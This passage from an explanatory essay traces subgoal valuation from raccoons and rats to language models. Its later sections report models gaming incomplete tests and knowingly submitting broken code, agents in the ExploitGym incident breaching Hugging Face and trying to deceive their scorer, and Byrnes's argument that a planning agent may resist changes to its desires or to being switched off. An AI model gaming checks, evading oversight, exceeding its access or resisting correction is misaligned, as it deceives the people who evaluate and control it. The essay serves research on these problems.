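But learned value alone doesn't explain why the raccoon holds on to the coin. If food worth 10 arrives one step after the raccoon drops the coin, and the discount factor is 0.9, then dropping it now is worth 9 and rubbing it for one more step first is worth 8.1, so an agent that chooses by value lets go. It holds on only if the rubbing is itself rewarding. With a reward of 1 per step, rubbing forever is worth 10, more than the 9 for dropping the coin. The raccoon then behaves like an agent whose designer has given a reward for a subgoal that is valuable only because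 it leads to the goal.

The Brelands argued that learned behaviour drifts towards instinct wherever an animal has strong instincts that resemble the trained act, and they called this instinctive drift. Raccoons, for example, instinctively rub and wash their food, which can take the shell off a crayfish, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands thought instinctive drift explained why the animals did more work for less food, which neither laziness nor the pursuit of reward could explain, and why hunger made the problem worse.

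Later experiments support a mixture of the two explanations. In the early 1980s, Timberlake and colleagues rolled ball bearings past rats just before feeding them. The rats grabbed and chewed the bearings even when they didn't have to touch them to get the food. Instinct alone wouldn't make a rat chew steel, so the rats must have learned that the bearings signalled food. But raccoons trained to put a basketball through a hoop didn't try to wash it, presumably because it was too big to handle like food. Animals seem to learn which objects to treat as food, and then handle those objects by instinct.

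### Does the brain reward a subgoal?

The Brelands' animals earned food only for completing the whole task, so any reward from handling coins had to come from inside the animal. Hierarchical reinforcement learning deliberately adds internal rewards for subgoals, such as Dietterich's pseudo-rewards. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, looked for signs of such rewards in the human brain.

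Their volunteers used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then to a house, in a task based on Dietterich's taxi. While the truck was on its way to the package, the package sometimes jumped to a new place. The experimenters chose some of these places so that the package was further away but the whole route stayed the same length. These places lie on an ellipse whose foci are the truck and the house, because every route from one focus to the other through a point on the ellipse has the same length.

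Suppose the package is 4 moves from the truck and the house is 6 moves from the package, and then the package jumps to a place 7 moves from the truck and 3 from the house. The whole trip still takes 10 moves, so with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the delivery, it is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, before and after the jump. An agent that learns only from deliveries therefore has no prediction error. But if a hierarchical agent also gets a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching the package, the value of that subtask falls from 0.66 to 0.48, which produces a prediction error.

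In the first experiment, 9 people did the task while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Jumps that moved the package further from the truck produced a more negative voltage at the top of the head than jumps that left the distance unchanged. Disappointing news about a reward usually produces a similar signal. Another 30 people did the task in a brain scanner. The more the distance to the package increased, the more activity they showed in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the front of the brain. Among 14 people for whom the package jumped closer, activity rose in the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds to unexpectedly good news about a reward.

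A simpler explanation is that people enjoyed reaching the package. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then predict the same signals without a hierarchy. To test this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues asked 22 more people to choose between two packages on each trip. If reaching a package were worth 0.5 in itself, a ten-move trip would be worth 0.75 with a package 2 moves away and 0.61 with one 6 moves away, so people would prefer the nearer package even though both trips took equally long.

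The length of the whole trip strongly affected people's choices, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect. This doesn't rule out a small reward for reaching the package, and the experimenters had recorded brain activity from a different group of people.

The evidence for these brain signals has become less certain. In 2019, Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues moved the package closer for 30 new volunteers and found no response in the nucleus accumbens (*Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*). Activity increased in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the region from the first study. It had also increased when the package moved further away, so it seems to reflect how surprising the news is but not whether the news is good. A learner needs to know whether the news is good to correct a weight in the right direction.

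In a second experiment, with 40 people, each jump changed both the distance to the package and the length of the trip. The medial prefrontal cortex now responded only to trip length. This experiment also deducted points for detours, which may have made people pay more attention to the whole route. Either way, the brain doesn't seem to track progress towards a subgoal at all times.

An internal reward for subgoals may make people prefer options that bring them no benefit (Mas-Herrero, 2019). In the paper's experiment, people gradually came to prefer an option that reached its subgoal more often, although it earned them no more money. Volunteers in the delivery task, who could see the whole route on the screen, showed no such preference. People may be more likely to mistake reaching a subgoal for earning a reward when they have to learn each option's value from experience.

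### Byrnes: one score for means and ends

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like systems might be motivated, proposes a broader account of how people come to want things, in which the brain learns a value function that scores each thought as it arises. A thought can be about an outcome, a plan, an action or a song, and people pursue the thoughts that score highest. Because a thought always leaves something out, the same future can seem attractive or unattractive depending on how someone thinks about it.

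Byrnes doesn't think the brain marks a high score as belonging to a means or an end. For example, the thought of taking out his first smartphone and checking Twitter at first scored well only because of the part about Twitter. After a while, taking out the phone came to score well on its own, and he found himself doing it without knowing why.

The two stages resemble the rats with 100 and 500 rewarded presses. If Twitter shut down, someone in the first stage would leave the phone alone, while someone in the second might keep reaching for it, at least for a while. Byrnes expects the score to fall again if the predicted reward repeatedly doesn't come. His evidence for the second stage is mostly introspection, and the failed habit experiments are a reason to be careful about how common that stage is.

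A means can also score highly without any such history. Someone who plans to pick the lock on a cabinet and eat the sweets inside is already thinking about the sweets, so the whole plan scores well even if they have never picked a lock. Byrnes doubts that people often sustain very long plans this way. Someone who saves for years to buy a car usually also enjoys being a person who saves, because friends approve of it. On this view, people who seem patient in pursuing a distant goal are partly motivated by an immediate reward for the means.

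Bodily needs affect desire through a second layer. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to predict the physical consequences of a plan, such as eating a lot or tasting salt. Older parts of the brain then turn those predictions into a score, adding points for food when the body is hungry and subtracting them when it is full. This would explain the salt experiment without assuming any new learning. The learned predictions also prepare the body, for instance by making the mouth water. A raccoon that has learned to expect food from a coin might start handling the coin like food for the same reason.

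### An agent that foresees changes to its own desires

Direct stimulation of the brain can also reward an animal. In experiments that began in the 1950s, rats pressed a lever that sent current through a wire in their brains, and some kept pressing for a day or more without stopping to eat. Researchers have borrowed the term "wireheading" for an artificial agent that takes control of its own reward signal.

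Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which an agent wants more reward but also cares about other things, from a strong one, in which it wants only reward. He thinks most people have at most the weak kind. They like feeling good, but would not give up everything else they care about for it.

His explanation depends on how the brain assigns credit. A child learns that sweets predict a pleasant reward. As an adult, the same person learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. But the idea of sweets already predicts it correctly, so no prediction error remains to make the idea of brain signals attractive. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers" and relates it to blocking, a result in animal learning. If a rat already knows that a noise predicts a shock, and a light then comes on with the noise, the rat learns little about the light.

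A person can know about a reward without wanting it. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, believes that it would produce intense feelings, but he is almost indifferent to the thought of taking it. This is because the process that changes his desires responds mainly to experience, which is also why people become addicted by taking cocaine rather than by reading about it.

An agent that understands this can foresee how its desires will change, and may object. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream can accept that they may one day prefer strawberry, but would be horrified to learn that they will gradually stop loving their children. They judge both changes by what they want now. Byrnes therefore expects an artificial agent that plans ahead to interfere, by default, with whatever updates its desires. It might instead come to want the updating to continue, but only if its designers brought that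 about.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent's desires match its reward perfectly, because such an agent would want whatever produces the most reward, including control of the reward signal. With no match at all, its desires would be random. Byrnes also warns that a wireheading agent might not be passive. If it expected people to switch it off and repair it, it would have a reason to stop them first.

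### Shard theory: many desires, each with its own triggers

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed another account, shard theory, which draws partly on Byrnes's work. They suggest that reward strengthens whatever computations in the brain led up to it. When a baby happens to drink some juice, the reward strengthens the tendency to reach for juice that is in view. As the child learns more about the world, the tendency grows to include walking to the kitchen or asking a parent. Pope and Turner call such a cluster of learned influences a shard.

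Each shard is active mainly in situations like those that formed it, and the active shards together determine what a person does. For example, if someone's interest in health counts for 3 at breakfast and their interest in cake counts for 1, they decide to skip dessert. At dinner, with the cake on the table, their interest in it rises to 5 and they eat it, even though neither the cake nor their health has changed.

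According to both Byrnes and shard theory, people learn most of what they want from simple inborn rewards, their desires can vary with the situation, and a person or an agent trained by reward doesn't usually pursue reward as such. On both accounts, a person might refuse a drug that would bring a great deal of reward because they judge the plan to take it by their present desires, which addiction wouldn't satisfy.

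Byrnes's account and shard theory differ on what reward does to a desire once it exists. Byrnes treats a desire as a prediction that the brain keeps correcting until it matches the reward. In shard theory, reward explains how a shard formed, but the shard need not predict reward accurately. The shard can also influence what the person experiences next. For example, someone who loves their job may avoid situations that would weaken that love, so the correction Byrnes expects may never happen.

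Blocking fits Byrnes's version more directly. If reward strengthened everything that preceded it, the rat would learn about the light as well as the noise. Shard theory can explain the result if only unexpected rewards strengthen anything, but that assumption makes it more similar to Byrnes's version than it first appears.

The devaluation results also count against the simplest reading of shard theory. Food had strengthened lever pressing in all of Adams and Dickinson's rats, yet after the food was devalued, some of them pressed less before pressing had ever led to a bad outcome. A strengthened reflex can't explain this. Pope and Turner also allow for shards that use knowledge of the world to plan for food, and such a shard could produce the result, but then the planning explains it and the strengthening of past actions adds little. The rats with 500 rewarded presses fit the simple reading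 better.

Salt is even harder to explain with a theory based on past reward, because the rats had never found it rewarding. Byrnes's second layer explains it easily. But that layer adds points for food whenever the body is hungry, so it should have made Balleine's hungry rats press more at once, and they didn't. Byrnes could answer that the rats hadn't yet learned to think of the new food as filling. Neither account predicts which actions will adjust immediately and which will need fresh experience, so these experiments don't decide between them.

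### From animals to artificial agents

A rat can keep working for food it won't eat, which shows that a learning system can go on pursuing a means after the end has lost its value. The salt experiment shows that a learned attraction can reverse at once when a need changes. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* treats this reversal as a reason for optimism, because if evolution produced a simple way to redirect learned behaviour through a few outside controls, engineers may be able to build one too.

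The essay calls its evidence for large artificial systems speculative. One reader objected to blending learned policies on practical grounds, since a driver who half wants to turn left and half wants to turn right shouldn't drive straight ahead. The brain seems to choose one plan and suppress the other, so an artificial agent would need a way to do the same.

Experiments on animals can't show how often an artificial agent will behave in the same way. An animal's reward also differs from a program's. Juechems and Summerfield point out that a designer gives an artificial agent its reward through a separate channel, while an animal has to work out how good something is from taste, warmth and its own condition. The rewards of animals and people also accumulate, as body fat or money in the bank, and change what they need next. The points in a video game usually do neither, so an artificial agent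 may have nothing that corresponds to being full.

Instinct is another difference. The raccoon had an inherited habit of washing food before it ever saw a coin, but a network that starts from random numbers has no inherited way of eating, so if it holds on to tokens, its training must be the reason. Some parallels do seem to come from learning itself. After Brown and Young's agents had learned to seek red diamonds, they learned less about crosses from training on a red cross, much as a rat that already relies on the noise learns little about the light.

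Researchers can use the devaluation test on artificial agents, but it works only if the agent can learn, without repeating the action, that the outcome has become worthless. Adams and Dickinson's rats learned this by eating the food away from the lever. A simple learner that stores one number for each action can't learn this way and will fail the test however little training it has had. An agent with a model of the world can update the model, and one that understands language can read that the food is now bad.

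## Language-model agents rewarded for steps and scores

A language model has no visible table of values where researchers can look up how much it wants each subgoal. When a model that is writing a program decides to run the tests before finishing a function, the decision appears as text, with no number showing how much the model values that step.

Training sometimes involves such a number. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of training models to solve mathematics problems, one of which trains a second network to estimate value. They preferred a method without a second network, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and the method compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven. If three answers are right and earn 1, each right answer gets 1 − 2/7, or 0.71, and each wrong one gets 0 − 3/7, or −0.43. Training then makes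 the right answers more likely.

Even when training uses a value network, the finished model normally writes its answers without it. Researchers therefore have to infer the model's desirability weights from its behaviour, its written reasoning or the activity inside its network. Behaviour often fits more than one set of weights, as it did with the key collector. Written reasoning leaves things out. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found that a model's reasoning while it worked omitted about a third of the understanding of loopholes it showed under direct questioning. They also measured the network's activity, but they used the model's own answers to decide what to look for, so those measurements aren't fully independent of the answers.

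### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether an answer matches the correct one. It is easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but it doesn't identify which step was wrong. A model that writes forty steps and makes its only mistake in the twelfth gets the same 0 as one that was wrong from the start.

A process reward gives each step its own score. It usually comes from a process reward model, a second model trained to judge steps, often on examples people have marked right or wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this dense feedback helps with long reasoning, but warns that the labels are expensive and that models can game the scores. If the process reward model rewards steps that merely look plausible, the language model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

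The scale of the scores also affects what the model learns. In the textbook's formula, the reward for a step is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the step is correct. A step with a probability of 0.9 gets −0.105, so five such steps total −0.53 and ten total −1.05. Because no step can score above zero, even a good extra step lowers the total, which encourages the model to write as few steps as it can. Scoring good steps above zero encourages it to write more of them.

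### Why adding up the scores goes wrong

Cheng and colleagues' process reward model gives sound steps positive scores and mistaken steps negative ones. They show its effect on one answer that a language model gave during training to a question about rotating a complex number. In the first three of the answer's nine steps, the language model thinks about the problem, and in the other six it tries to solve it and gets the wrong result.

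| Step | Score | Credit when scores add up | Credit weighted towards the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
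| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

In the third column, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. The model therefore learns to think about the problem but avoid solving it. Step 4 becomes less likely even though it scored 0.90.

The whole answer scores 2.54 despite being wrong. It would have scored 2.71 if the model had stopped after the third step, and 5.24 if the model had added three more thinking steps worth 0.9 each without correcting any mistakes. Potential-based shaping would later cancel such gains, but this scoring does not.

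Cheng and colleagues instead give a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. Every step up to and including that one gets the same score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. Here the seventh step scores lowest, so the first seven steps would each get −0.70. The extra thinking steps wouldn't raise the solution's score, because they wouldn't change the lowest step score.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softened version that multiplies each score by a share, with lower scores getting larger shares. A temperature setting controls how strongly the shares favour the lowest-scoring step. The last column of the table uses a temperature of 1, which spreads the blame across all nine steps but gives the most to step 5, where the first mistake occurs. At 0.1, the temperature in their main experiments, the whole answer would get about −0.66, close to the lowest score.

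This removes the reward for padding, but it doesn't make the model solve the problem. An answer that stopped after the three thinking steps would have a lowest step score of 0.75, so it would do slightly better than a complete and correct solution whose weakest step scored 0.70.

### What scoring by the weakest step achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five sets of competition-level questions. Their main model averaged 39.5 per cent before training. When they added up the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30 per cent. With the weakest-step rule, the model reached 49.3 per cent using process rewards alone. With outcome rewards alone it reached 48.3 per cent, but needed about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

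The best result, 53.3 per cent, came from combining process rewards with checked answers for a tenth of the problems. Almost all of the gain over process rewards alone came from one test, on which the score rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. The average on the other four rose by only 0.6 points. The combination also beat process rewards alone on the two other models, by 2 and 3 points, so checked answers probably help, though by less than in the best result.

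The weakest-step rule delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. When the main model trained on process rewards alone, its step scores rose sharply after about 270 steps while its answers got worse. It had learned to write irrelevant text, such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows. In another experiment, an unsuitable way of comparing answers penalized those with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

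Checking the final answer didn't stop every problem either. In one run with doubled process rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checker still accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving repetitive answers no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their measure of repetition didn't detect.

Work published in 2026 still treats step scores as easy to game. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) also objects that a single number for each step gives an agent no written guidance on how to fix a complicated mistake. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the way rewards spread credit across steps among the causes of gaming, along with biases towards answers of a certain length. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that researchers have studied models that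 score steps much less than models that score whole answers, and cites evidence that step-scoring models often rely on shallow signs of consistency.

Rewarding only the final answer can favour a different shortcut. A model that can't derive an answer may guess one and check whether it fits, which gets more reward on average than giving up. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why models often reach correct answers to science questions by searching for them. The paper doesn't claim to have shown the cause, and testing the conjecture would require a controlled training experiment.

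### A model that learned what its tests would accept

Beigi and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on a related problem. They trained models to write programs, and the proxy reward was the share of tests each program passed. This set of tests was incomplete and had three known loopholes. One let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. A complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, measured whether the programs really worked.

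For the first hundred or so steps, the main model improved on both the complete and the incomplete tests. Its average score on the complete tests reached 0.49 but fell to 0.12 by the end, while its score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. By then, about 65 per cent of its programs were cheats, which did well on the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones almost entirely.

Throughout training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one worked, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit a gap between the two. Two other language models graded the replies. The model became noticeably better at judging programs after about 27 steps, at predicting what the tests would accept after 47, and at explaining loopholes after 103. It began sustained cheating only after 164 steps.

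The model's descriptions of its cheating programs changed too. At step 40, it described 82 per cent of them as correct solutions. At step 200, it described only 14 per cent as correct and 74 per cent as wrong. In one case it wrote that its program didn't sort a list as the task required but would pass the tests, and then submitted it.

These abilities helped predict later cheating. Some versions of the model cheated less than 5 per cent of the time but did well on all three questions. Twenty steps later they were cheating 37 per cent of the time. Versions that already cheated 15 to 30 per cent of the time but did badly on the questions reached only 25 per cent.

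Around step 180, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and changed the reward without telling the copies. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the copies moved to the remaining one, which accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of their cheating after 60 more steps. When they switched to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent, but the model could still recognize and explain the loopholes almost as well as before. After 80 steps on the complete tests, they brought back the faulty ones, and sustained cheating returned in 22 steps.

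The model still knew about the loopholes, but its tendency to use them depended on the reward. That knowledge doesn't show that it still wanted to cheat while the complete tests were in use, since an honest programmer also benefits from knowing what a test misses. Nor does its move to another loophole show that it was looking for reward, because training could have simply strengthened whatever behavior now earned reward.

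The internal measurements have a similar limit. Beigi and colleagues found patterns of activity that correlated with the three abilities. Removing all three patterns reduced cheating by 26 percentage points and barely affected the model's coding accuracy in a separate test. But it also meant that fewer honest but incomplete programs passed the faulty tests, and ordinary failures increased. The patterns therefore seem to help the model pass tests both honestly and by cheating.

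Gaming a test may also affect what a model does elsewhere. Beigi and colleagues cite work, including *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), in which models trained on coding tasks with loopholes later pretended to share their trainers' aims, made up harmful goals or sabotaged unrelated tasks. In Beigi and colleagues' own experiment, versions of the model that better understood the loopholes also gave more harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding. The understanding came about 45 steps before the harmful answers, but both grew as training went on, so this is weak evidence that one caused the other.

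### Agents that tried to find out how they would be scored

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test.

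Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. They did the investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Each task required an agent to obtain a piece of data, called a flag, from a program by using one particular weakness. The test's developers had unintentionally made this impossible in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. Agents with impossible tasks found each other on an unauthorized message board and soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it.

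Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI hadn't included this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that the check exists, so it sees only a 5 per cent chance of passing by submitting the flag. If understanding the scorer would raise its chance to 50 per cent, that subgoal has a weight of 0.45. Once the agent learns that there is no check, it knows that submitting the flag will work, so the weight falls to zero. In this example, the agent values information about the scorer only as a means, but overvalues it because of a false belief, much as Yudkowsky's imagined mind uses fire to wet a sponge.

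Some evidence suggests that subgoals had begun to displace the agents' original tasks. The investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in shared equipment or credentials. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30. Many had no clear account of how the attack would help with their own task and just hoped to find something useful.

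Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. One had a very large budget left but agreed to end its run early for an experiment, reasoning that its chance of passing might already be close to zero. Another decided against trying to tamper with the scoring after estimating that the attempt would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might spoil its own task in more than 20 per cent. An agent that wanted to defeat the scorer as an end in itself would have had less reason to make that calculation.

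The agents may also have been following instructions from one another. About a quarter of the 100 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or they were dividing up the job. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. Helping the group could therefore have been a trained habit, and the group happened to want information about the scorer.

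In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader blames the test for pushing agents towards this behaviour, because an agent with an impossible task expects to fail unless it cheats. Another points out that the test's published code includes the check the agents feared. The agents were wrong to believe that OpenAI's version had this check, but their belief was reasonable for the test as published.

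Wijk and colleagues warn that they didn't inspect the classification of motives in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The model made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives the agent.

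The investigation was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested the analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. METR's remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

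To help separate the explanations, researchers could give an agent a valid flag, convince it that nobody will check how it got the flag, and see whether it still investigates the scorer. An agent that treats the information as a means should submit the flag and stop. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this with the model used for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down.

### Do trained models seek reward?

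An agent that tries to deceive its scorer looks as if it wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that training by reward wouldn't generally produce an agent that wants it. In his view, as in shard theory, the agent acts on whatever tendencies reward has strengthened. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza.

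Gwern, a writer on AI, disagrees. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes his view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The dispute comes partly from the word "target". A learning algorithm changes a model so that it earns more reward, but this doesn't settle what the finished model is trying to do. For example, the key collector was rewarded during training for opening chests, but it still went after spare keys.

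In 2023, Turner limited his claim to training that strengthens or weakens actions directly, without learning a model of the world to plan with. Critics answer that this limit excludes people and the most capable AI systems. The limit doesn't clearly exclude language models, since his note names the training method PPO, and Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of update.

As language models began to cheat on tests more often, people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied on his site, TurnTrout, by distinguishing reward optimization from specification gaming. A model games the specification when it satisfies a task's stated requirements in an unintended way, such as by writing the expected answers into its program. It optimizes reward if it rewrites its reward function to give the highest possible number. Turner thinks nearly everything researchers have observed is specification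 gaming.

Turner's main evidence is an earlier Anthropic study. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* tried to lead a model step by step towards changing its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against a strong general desire for reward. But a model that wanted reward and had learned not to tamper could behave the same way, and he acknowledges that the study doesn't test for such a model.

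A model's reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AI systems think.

Turner has nevertheless become less confident in his 2022 argument that an agent couldn't easily learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet have learned what reward was. A language model has learned about reward from text before this kind of training begins. Training could therefore strengthen its thoughts about reward and produce what shard theory calls a shard that seeks reward. The model may also have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems pursue reward, and may come to behave that way.

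He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, in a variety of situations, and try to influence the reward signal, which could include deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

The 2026 evidence falls between his two categories. One of the loopholes in Beigi and colleagues' experiment let a program change how the tests ran. The tests produced the reward, so using this loophole was close to changing the reward function. The model also cheated when it knew that its programs didn't work. But a correct program would also have passed the incomplete tests, so the model never had to give up reward to complete the task. It could have learned to write whatever the tests accepted without caring about the reward.

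The ExploitGym agents went further by trying to deceive the scorer and alter the records it might read. They devised these methods during the test, so their behavior is harder to explain as a fixed habit. But many had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, so they couldn't choose a completed task over a passing score. They were also trying to pass an evaluation, whose score isn't necessarily a reward used in training. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others, which doesn't fit a simple desire for their own reward.

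A test with a deliberate mistake would supply the missing choice between completing the task and earning the reward. Suppose a task clearly asks for the number of days in a leap year, but the test accepts only 365. A model that answers 366 completes the task but earns no reward, while one that answers 365 and writes in its reasoning that this is wrong earns the reward without completing the task. Even the second model might only have learned that tests usually show what the user wants. Researchers could check this by telling it that the test is faulty and that the user will ignore the result. If it still answered 365, an attempt to help the user would no longer explain the answer, but a habit of satisfying tests still could.
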